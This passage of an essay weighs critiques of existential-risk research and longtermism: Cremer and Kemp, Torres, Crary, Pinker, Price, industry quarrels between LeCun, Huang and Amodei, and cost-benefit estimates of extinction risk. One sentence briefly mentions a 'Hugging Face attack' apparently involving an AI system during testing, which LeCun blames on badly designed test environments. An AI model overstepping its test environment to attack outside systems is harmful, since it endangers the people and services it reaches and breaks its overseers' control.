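*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists responsible for this analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Someone who takes it as the actual chance of disaster is far more overconfident than Ord is about his 1 in 6. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero to each of four questions about extinction, though they may only have been rounding.

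Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their own models, but argue that this means guessing, because no model can be used to calculate how likely it is to be wrong or how high the risk would be if it were. They are right that the 1% is a guess. But someone who takes the report's one in a billion at face value is also guessing that the chance of a dangerous error is practically nil. Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

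The formula lowers alarming estimates as well. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Ord's arguments are worthless, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if they were. Her overall estimate would be about 1 in 12, half of Ord's. If she were 90% sure that they were worthless, it would be about 1 in 57. To bring it below 1 in 500, she would have to be more than 99% sure.

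## Who may speak and decide for humanity

How much money or freedom to give up to reduce extinction risk depends on what people value, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle the question. Some critics complain that a small group of philosophers, donors and engineers has answered it for everyone else and presented its own values as humanity's.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make this complaint in detail. They welcome research on human extinction, but argue that one moral outlook has dominated it since Bostrom's early papers. They call this outlook the techno-utopian approach and find three beliefs behind it:

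- Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming what Bostrom calls posthuman.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total, so every additional happy person makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism puts the long-run future first in the choices to which it applies.

The beliefs reinforce one another. If posthuman lives would be much better than ours, and every extra life counts, then a galaxy full of posthumans would be worth more than almost anything people could do for each other now. Cremer and Kemp claim that the field's best-known books and papers share the general vision, not that everyone in the field holds all three beliefs.

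Bostrom built this vision into a later definition of existential risk. In 2013 he described technological maturity as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and counted a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. This definition puts a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with that classification.

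Cremer and Kemp have little direct evidence about what most people think. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. But philosophers are not the public, and people who never joined a transhumanist association might still like some of its ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many would. They also accept that an unpopular view can be correct. They argue that relying on a single unusual moral theory is risky because nobody knows which theory is right and everyone has to live with the results.

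The field's ideas already reach governments. The UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risks in a major report, and a British think tank has passed researchers' advice to the government. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI work concerned existential risk.

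### Remedies that could do harm

Cremer and Kemp worry most about "response risk", the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will itself do great harm. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". He imagined someone inventing a weapon so cheap and destructive that a few people could devastate civilization. To prevent this, he considered making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched the recordings and could send drones or police to stop a suspect. He added that, in some scenarios, governments would need such a system before anyone invented the weapon.

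Bostrom was exploring a hypothetical danger, but his paper appeared in a policy journal and listed policy implications. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use it to justify a surveillance state, and so bring about the value lock-in that longtermists dread. Governments have often expanded their powers in frightening times. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. During the Cold War, it gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons.

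That last example is good evidence of response risk, but it has nothing to do with longtermism. American leaders gave presidents this power because they feared a Soviet attack on people who were already alive. Any sufficiently frightening danger can lead to emergency powers. Counting trillions of future lives makes the problem worse, because almost any harm to people today will then look small.

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of being too willing to build dangerous technology. Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk, yet *The Precipice* recommends making advanced AI safe through research rather than stopping or delaying its development. If humanity must reach technological maturity to fulfil its potential, a permanent ban would be a catastrophe. Many in the field also think that bans would fail. In reply, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems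 to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty shows that governments can sometimes give up a military technology, but companies expect to earn far more from AI than anyone expected to earn from weather control.

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers separate the study of risk from ethics. Scientists can study how much soot a nuclear war would produce and whether the survivors could grow food without agreeing on why extinction would be bad. Philosophers can argue separately about that and about which kinds of society are worth preserving. People with opposed values could then use the same estimates. The separation would also prevent the common mistake of journalists reporting Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of extinction, although it includes futures in which people survive under permanent tyranny.

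Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the separation can never be complete, because researchers need values to decide which dangers are worth studying. They consider it even more important to bring people with different values and beliefs into the field, and to let the public judge its recommendations. They want citizens' assemblies to examine policies against existential risk, and ordinary voters to approve them. They cite a theoretical result by Hong and Page that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a more uniform group whose members are individually better at solving them. It is unclear whether this holds for extinction, because nobody can check the answers. It is easier to accept their other argument, that citizens would be very unlikely to let anyone sacrifice a billion of them to make a distant utopia slightly more probable. But future people can't vote, and an assembly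 might care as little about them as present governments do.

### Vast stakes and living people

Torres is more worried about the arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10^14 people are yet to be born, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. In Current Affairs, Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this amount. Torres says that, by their reasoning, they would have to flip a coin to choose.

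Very little of the second button's value comes from people alive today. A millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, so for the eight billion people now living, that reduction in risk is worth about 80 lives. The other 999,920 lives are those of people who may never exist. At a constant extinction risk of 1% per century, the expected number of future people would be only about a trillion, and the second button would be worth 10,000 lives. The two buttons are therefore equal only if humanity's future is very long and a life that never begins counts as much as a life cut short.

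Torres thinks that people who reason this way will come to regard atrocities as minor. Bostrom once described a recoverable collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres also warns that people who think the stakes are astronomical may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. As evidence, Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. If the report is true, this is serious professional intimidation, but it is very far from the "genocidal catastrophe" that Torres says longtermism has all the ingredients for.

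Longtermists can reply that some acts are wrong however much good they might do. They can also distrust any calculation that would justify a massacre, since the calculation is much more likely to be mistaken than the massacre is to help humanity. Both replies are reasonable, but the first adds a moral rule that the calculation doesn't contain.

A less violent example shows why such rules matter. In a 2013 dissertation, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive. He later added a note saying he did not think lives in rich countries were intrinsically more valuable, and that public health work should generally favour worse-off countries. But he had shown how concern for the distant future could reverse the ordinary duty to help the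 people who need it most.

### Justice and private money

The philosopher Alice Crary also discusses Beckstead in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, but she objects to the whole method of adding up wellbeing from no particular point of view. She argues that to understand what is wrong with racial oppression, people need to know its history and the institutions that keep it going, which someone who only adds up wellbeing will miss.

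Crary therefore rejects even the modest alternative of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer would rather help people escape poverty and get an education. If this is the hinge of history, he says, helping them is as likely as almost anything to send things in the right direction, and if it isn't, the help will still have done good. Crary thinks his approach would leave the causes of poverty in place. She objects similarly to how Ord and MacAskill treat climate change. They discuss clean energy and international agreements to cut emissions, but she thinks they don't really recognize that preventing disaster will require large changes to the economy and to people's values.

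Crary also criticises philanthropy, because tax exemptions for rich foundations cost the public money that voters could have decided how to spend, and because the donors hardly answer to anyone. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was one of longtermism's biggest funders until it went bankrupt in November 2022. MacAskill had advised its charitable fund, which committed $14 million to his main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Crary regards the suspected fraud at FTX as a side issue, because she thinks rich donors would have too much power even if all of them were honest.

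Her argument about power applies to every large foundation, including those that pay for vaccines. It is a reason to regulate them all, but not a reason to think extinction is less likely or less bad. People who fear extinction can also seek to change the economic system. Cremer and Kemp, for example, blame much of the danger on arms industries, technology companies and powerful states, and want researchers to study the political and economic causes of risk.

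### Where people with different values agree

Ord answers the charge of imposing values by proposing to postpone the decision about humanity's future. He defines humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. He wants people to make themselves safe first, and then take a long time to discuss which future to pursue, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Extinction would remove every option, including those his critics prefer.

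Cremer and Kemp disagree with Ord that humanity can reach safety first and decide what its potential is later. They think people must know what that potential is before they can say what threatens it. Ord counts a permanent return to foraging as an existential catastrophe, but someone who values freedom and equality more than industry might not. Worldwide surveillance would make some people feel safe and seem like a catastrophe to others.

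They grant, however, that almost everyone might agree on avoiding extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Cremer and Kemp find a strong case that many moral theories should be concerned about extinction, but no convincing case that many support longtermism. Ord's reply therefore works for extinction but not for his wider idea of existential catastrophe.

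Surveys are only a limited guide to what the public thinks. Cremer and Kemp cite 2019 experiments by Schubert and colleagues, who found that ordinary people's intuitions about extinction overlapped with researchers' arguments in some contexts, though the result depended heavily on the framing of the questions. Caviola and colleagues found that support for adding future people also varied with the context. Wording also affects the answers when surveys ask people to estimate the chance of extinction.

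Cremer and Kemp also report that the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strongly supports action on climate change. Citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended sweeping changes to laws and economic incentives. This is some evidence that ordinary people, not only an eccentric elite, want protection from global disasters. But nuclear war and climate change threaten people who are already alive, so support for preventing them doesn't show that people would make sacrifices for distant generations.

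### The distraction argument

Many critics of AI companies say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly because of biased data. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument from newspapers, interviews and blogs. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms in four ways: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

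Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster progress then made more people afraid. Even if the warnings did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. Academics and civil society groups, as well as executives, signed a prominent statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

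Experiments provide more direct evidence on public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the finding that gives their paper its title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to a University of Zurich press release, people remained aware of present threats even when they encountered apocalyptic warnings. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

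This is good evidence against the idea that a person can worry about only one danger at a time. But legislators and donors face tighter limits. A parliament has a limited number of days to debate AI, and a donor can't spend the same dollar on both bednets and AI safety. Many longtermists openly want to move money from present problems to future ones, so for charitable spending the critics are partly right. Whether moving the money is a distraction or a sensible choice depends on how large the risk is and how much the money can reduce it.

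Companies can also benefit from a focus on AI's current problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that these problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. That position suited a company building more powerful AI, just as talk about the distant future might suit a company that wanted to avoid rules today.

### Companies that warn about what they build

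The charge of arrogance is now common inside the AI industry, where some people who warn of catastrophe are also building the technology. An opinion article in Undark offers one cynical explanation for their warnings, that pointing to a hypothetical danger costs developers much less than dealing with the harm their products do now.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on modern AI, has made the accusation most directly. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was a "doomer" who kept working on human-level AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw only two explanations for this. Either Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to have AI. French Tech Journal's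 *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun later told the VivaTech conference in Paris there was "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in thinking only a few people could control AI. He compared people who want to restrict open AI models to those who resisted the printing press.

By October 2026, LeCun was calling Amodei "deluded" and saying he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him blaming the Hugging Face attack on badly designed test environments and calling such incidents entirely preventable. He may be right about the cause, but Schmidt and Pinker, in their reassurances, also assumed that people would take the obvious precautions, and OpenAI had not taken them.

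Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has made a similar charge, though reports differ about its target. In an April 2026 podcast, he said that some people develop a "God complex" when they become chief executives and begin to think they know everything. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) presented this as an attack on executives who spread hysteria about AI. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* treated it as a comment on predictions of mass unemployment. Ma's fuller account, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (2026), reports that Huang had called it "ridiculous" to frighten people with an existential threat, the end of democracy or the loss of half of all entry-level jobs. He had extinction in mind, but most of his argument was about jobs.

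In September, Jensen Huang said there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His remark came after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote that AI developers sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Extinction within four years is much less plausible than within a century, but a probability of exactly zero would still be overconfident.

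Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports Huang's suggestion that some companies that want to slow down are seeking protection from legal liability. The article also describes Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, independent evaluation and cooperation between companies and countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. None of the proposals the article describes would remove liability, though companies that agreed to slow down together might want an exemption from competition law.

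Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia is worth $5.3 trillion because AI companies buy its chips, and LeCun has started an AI company of his own. The critics also disagree about whether the warnings help the people who give them. Supporters of the distraction argument think they attract investment, while LeCun calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. LeCun calls this "paranoia", but it suggests that at least some of the people giving the warnings believe them.

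LeCun's two explanations for Amodei's behaviour, dishonesty and delusion, leave out a third. A developer might sincerely fear AI, expect rivals to build it anyway, and think it safer for a cautious company to stay among the leaders. He would still have to trust himself more than his competitors and take a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. Independent evaluators could check his work, but he would still decide whether to take that risk unless they or a government could stop him.

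His critics would also leave the decision to a few people. LeCun wants companies to publish powerful models openly, after which nobody can reliably recall them. Huang thinks existing laws on product liability and unauthorised access are enough. Those laws mostly punish companies or make them pay damages after they have done harm, and nobody could enforce them after human extinction.

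## Whether humility calls for less concern or more

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker quotes a remark by Eric Zencey, who wrote about environmental collapse: "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking." Zencey meant that people who believe they live in the last days can see their own lives as historically important. Zencey himself thought an apocalypse was coming, and he told Pinker that the seduction of apocalyptic thinking "doesn't make it wrong". "Indeed, it doesn't," Pinker conceded in a letter of January 2019, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker still thought Zencey was wrong, because Zencey ignored people's ability to invent their way out of shortages.

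A speaker's motive matters only when listeners have to rely on her judgment. Suppose a woman who sells concrete warns the villagers below the dam that it is unsound. If she shows them a crack, they can examine it themselves, and her business is irrelevant. If she offers only her professional opinion, they have to ask how often she would say the same about a sound dam. If she warns about 90% of unsound dams and 60% of sound ones, her warning raises the probability that this dam is unsound from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 67, whereas the alarm raised it to 1 in 12.

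If she gave the same warning about every dam, the villagers would learn nothing from it, and their estimate would return to 1 in 100, not fall to zero. Finding out that a witness is biased removes a reason to believe her, but it is not evidence that her claim is false.

Some of the case for worrying about extinction is like the crack, because anyone with the right training can check it. A calculation of how much soot a nuclear war would produce is one example. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is more like the professional opinion, so it matters whether he would have given a high figure whatever the evidence. MacAskill raised bias in this legitimate way when he called belief in the hinge of history "fishy".

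The same test applies to people who offer reassurance. In his letter, Pinker suggested that Torres attacked *Enlightenment Now* because it threatened Torres's career. Torres defended research on existential risk at the time and turned against longtermism only later. A defender of Torres could reply that Pinker had a book about human progress to protect. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price advises organisations to ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless those motives bear on the credibility of the advice. Price has an interest too, because he used to be academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, one of the institutes Pinker criticises.

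### The harm that false alarms do

Pinker's better argument is that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, because of what people do out of fear. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, and George W. Bush said the country could not wait for proof that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". Pinker also thinks that countries refuse to promise not to use nuclear weapons first partly because they want the option of using them against other supposed threats, such as bioterrorism.

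These cases are good evidence that alarm can get people killed. But in 2003 the American government went beyond worrying about a possibility and chose war. United Nations inspectors had been searching Iraq until days before the invasion, and further inspections could have found out more with far less harm. Investigation can also end a false alarm. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared.

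Pinker also argues that people have limited money, thought and anxiety to devote to risks. If someone adds murderous robots to a list that includes nuclear war, he says, people may judge the two equally probable because they can imagine both equally well. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi did not find that one danger distracted people from another, but they compared only dangers from AI.

He considers fatalism the greatest danger, since people who think humanity is doomed may see no point in making sacrifices. He cites a 2013 survey in which most of the people who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, they should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) gives the full results. The survey covered 2,073 adults in the United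 States, Britain, Canada and Australia, who could agree with as many of the statements as they liked. The table groups respondents by how likely they thought each event was in the next hundred years.

| Share who agreed | Way of life will end: below 50% | 50% or more | Humans will be wiped out: below 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
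| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35% | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| We must transform our way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope lies in a global movement for a better world | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

Pinker reported the 52% correctly, but left out that 42% of the less worried people also agreed. He summed up the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" The second statement is closest to this attitude, and people who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely to agree with it than other respondents. Nearly four-fifths of each group also wanted to transform how people live. The figures for extinction support him better, since people who thought it likely were 16 percentage points more likely to want to look after their own. The survey can't show that fear caused the difference, because pessimistic people may give gloomy answers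 to both questions.

Torres replied that fear can also make people act, and that learning how much humanity could lose had led Torres to join the field. Torres added that scholars of existential risk often write about hope, and that people's biases can lead them to underestimate disasters as well as exaggerate them.

A more recent study suggests that people's response depends on what they think will cause the disaster. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in their national American sample believed the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. People who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support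 prevention. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of human-made disaster makes people passive, though Billet believes that dread of climate change weakens young people's motivation. Support for extreme action also carries risks, since such action can include wars like the invasion of Iraq.

Pinker and Torres also disagreed about the Y2K bug. In the 1990s, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker pointed out that many countries and small businesses had done nothing to prepare and had no trouble either. Torres answered that the US Senate's final report had credited government and industry with averting a crisis, although they might have overspent by 30%. The unprepared countries are the best evidence because they show roughly what happens without precautions,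 but some of them may have used software already repaired elsewhere.

### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave advice almost opposite to Pinker's. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when a technology might endanger humanity's existence, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He thought nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of the whole species.

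Price takes a milder rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price suggests as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

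It would be extremely hard to show that a new technology met that standard, if only because the argument for its safety might contain a mistake. Requiring every new technology to meet the standard would stop almost all of them. The standard is much easier to accept as a guide to which dangers deserve study, because study takes few resources.

The difference between studying a danger and acting on it shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and lowers the chance of the disaster by p, but might raise it by q in some other way. The precaution is worth taking if

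(p − q) × L > C

If q is zero, p only has to be larger than C/L. So when the possible loss is a thousand times greater, a precaution can still be worth taking even if it is a thousand times less likely to matter, which is the reasoning behind Price's rule.

But if the precaution could itself cause the disaster, a larger L increases the precaution's possible harm as well as its possible benefit. For example, a country might bomb a rival's laboratory to stop it from building a doomsday weapon, and so start a war that kills everyone. If q is larger than p, the attack is unjustified however large L is, and a larger L makes it worse. Jonas's rule doesn't help here, because both choices come with a forecast of disaster.

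Two examples that Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas make the same point. Emergency rooms test many healthy people for heart attacks because missing one is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. So the burden of proof should fall on whoever could do more harm by being wrong. Someone who wants to put the whole world under surveillance is more like a prosecutor, and needs much better evidence than people who ask for money to study engineered diseases, who are more like the doctor ordering a test.

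### Counting only people now alive

The lives of people alive today can be enough to justify precautions against human extinction, though longtermists usually appeal to the number of people who may live in the future. If a $10 billion programme cut the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $125,000 each. If it cut the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it would save an expected 800, at $12.5 million each.

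To judge whether that is too much, governments use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). At that value, the programme would still be worth its cost with the smaller effect, but only just, since it would break even at a reduction of about 1 in 11 million.

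The programme looks less attractive to a government that counts only its own citizens. There are about 340 million Americans, so a 1-in-100,000 reduction would save 3,400, at about $2.9 million each. A 1-in-10-million reduction would save only 34, at nearly $300 million each. The break-even point for the United States alone is a reduction of about 1 in 480,000.

Not all American agencies still make this comparison. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths avoided by limiting two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said that its old method had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified and that it was considering other methods, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act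 Rulemaking* (2026). Critics make much the same objection to estimates of extinction risk. But the agency still has to decide how strict to be, and if it states only the costs in dollars, it may give the avoided deaths too little weight.

The effect of the $10 billion programme was an assumption. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to estimate how large the danger to living people is. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They then take Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, most of which he expects humanity would survive. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is

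1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. A programme that prevented one in a thousand of these catastrophes would cut each American's risk by 1 in 100,000, as in the first example.

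More than half of Shulman and Thornley's total comes from AI. For that part, they use Ord's 10% as the chance that AI will kill 5 billion people, although his figure also covers outcomes in which people survive under permanent tyranny. But their conclusion doesn't depend on Ord's figures. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.13% per decade. By Shulman and Thornley's comparison, that is still slightly higher than the risk of dying in a car accident. At that level, the benefit to Americans alone would justify the cost of the $10 billion programme if it eliminated about one six-hundredth of the extinction risk in the coming decade.

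The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that much larger sums could be justified. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average output. In most of the cases he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations were given no weight. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Jones notes that the right amount depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. The $100,000 figure also assumes that people would pay for a large reduction in risk at the same rate as for a small one, although few could find that much money.

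Precautions can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. Jones has separately asked how much existential risk to accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of his work for non-economists, explains that the answer depends mainly on how much growth AI would bring, how dangerous it is, and how much people would gain from further consumption. A cost-benefit analysis would favour too much caution if it left out the lost growth, and too little if it left out the deaths.

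Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis to the longtermist argument partly because it limits the costs governments would impose. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", since it would require governments to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Voters would not accept such costs. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

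### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

To be worth its cost with 8 billion lives at stake, the $10 billion programme had to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 11 million. With 10^24 lives at stake, the largest number Greaves and MacAskill use, a chance of about 1 in 1.4 billion trillion of saving them would be enough. Hardly anyone could say with confidence that a project's chance was lower than that.

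Philosophers compare this problem to Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom described in a 2009 paper. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies giving up earthly pleasures. In the modern version, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. When the man doesn't believe him, the stranger promises a bigger one. Unless the man's doubts grow as fast as the promises, the expected value of the deal will eventually exceed what is in his wallet, and he will have to hand it over.

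Schwitzgebel describes two ways to refuse. The first is to let doubt grow faster than the reward. If the man gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to getting $1, 1 in 4,000 to $2, 1 in 8,000 to $3, and halves the chance for each further dollar, all the stranger's promises together have an expected value of a quarter of a cent. Schwitzgebel thinks people should treat speculation about 10^30 future lives the same way.

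The second is to stop using expected value when the chances are extremely small, but it is hard to decide what counts as extremely small. If Americans have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a car accident each decade, someone who makes two trips a day has around a 1-in-7-million chance of dying on each trip. A driver who ignored every chance below one in a million would never fasten her seat belt. She should consider all her trips together, because her lifetime risk is not tiny.

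Most precautions against extinction are more like the seat belt than the mugger's offer. One programme may change the risk by only 1 in 10 million, but the total risk it helps to reduce is much larger, even by the superforecasters' estimate. The number of people now alive also limits the stakes, so a researcher who wants more money for pandemic defence can't make a weak proposal look better by adding another trillion living people. Price also sets the problem aside for AI, because many experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. That answer works only if there is reason to trust those experts' judgment, since the mugger could also claim a high probability.

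A precaution can lose this protection if people defend it by its effects on the distant future. A bunker with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preserving the human species may seem worth building if the calculation includes enough unborn people. Someone who counts only living people would need far better evidence that it would work.

### Precautions that the critics support

Pinker compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity to the Y2K panic, and he scorns many other doomsday scenarios. Yet he considers nuclear war and climate change real threats that are far from solved. He wants a price on carbon, nuclear forces taken off alert, and arsenals reduced and eventually eliminated. People who fear extinction can support all of these measures without agreeing with him about AI.

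Better defences against pandemics could also appeal to both sides. Shulman and Thornley list advanced protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and stricter laboratory safety. Many of these measures would save lives in ordinary epidemics even if nobody ever made an extinction-level pathogen. They therefore meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being worth having whether or not the risk of extinction is significant.

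People agree less about AI, but mostly not because their values differ. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the language models had to infer some unstated beliefs. But the finding suggests that LeCun and Yampolskiy could both support testing whether people can recover from an AI system's failures, as long as a failed test couldn't do lasting damage.

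Schwitzgebel's agreement with longtermists is more surprising, because he rejects their reasoning about the next billion years. He thinks a nuclear war would plausibly do more harm than good over the next thousand years, when descendants of dolphins are unlikely to build a civilization without human help. Over that period, he finds the specific actions that MacAskill and Ord recommend plausibly good, and he wants people to take AI and climate change seriously partly because of their possible effects in 600 years. He admits that even a thousand years is hard to predict. A medieval scholar could hardly have predicted what good and bad effects a new farming method or the Song dynasty's reunification of China would have a thousand years later.

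The different time horizons would matter for a project that did little for living people. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilization recover after a catastrophe. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify little spending on them unless living people were willing to pay to benefit later generations. Someone who looks a thousand years ahead, as Schwitzgebel does, might have good reason to pay for them.
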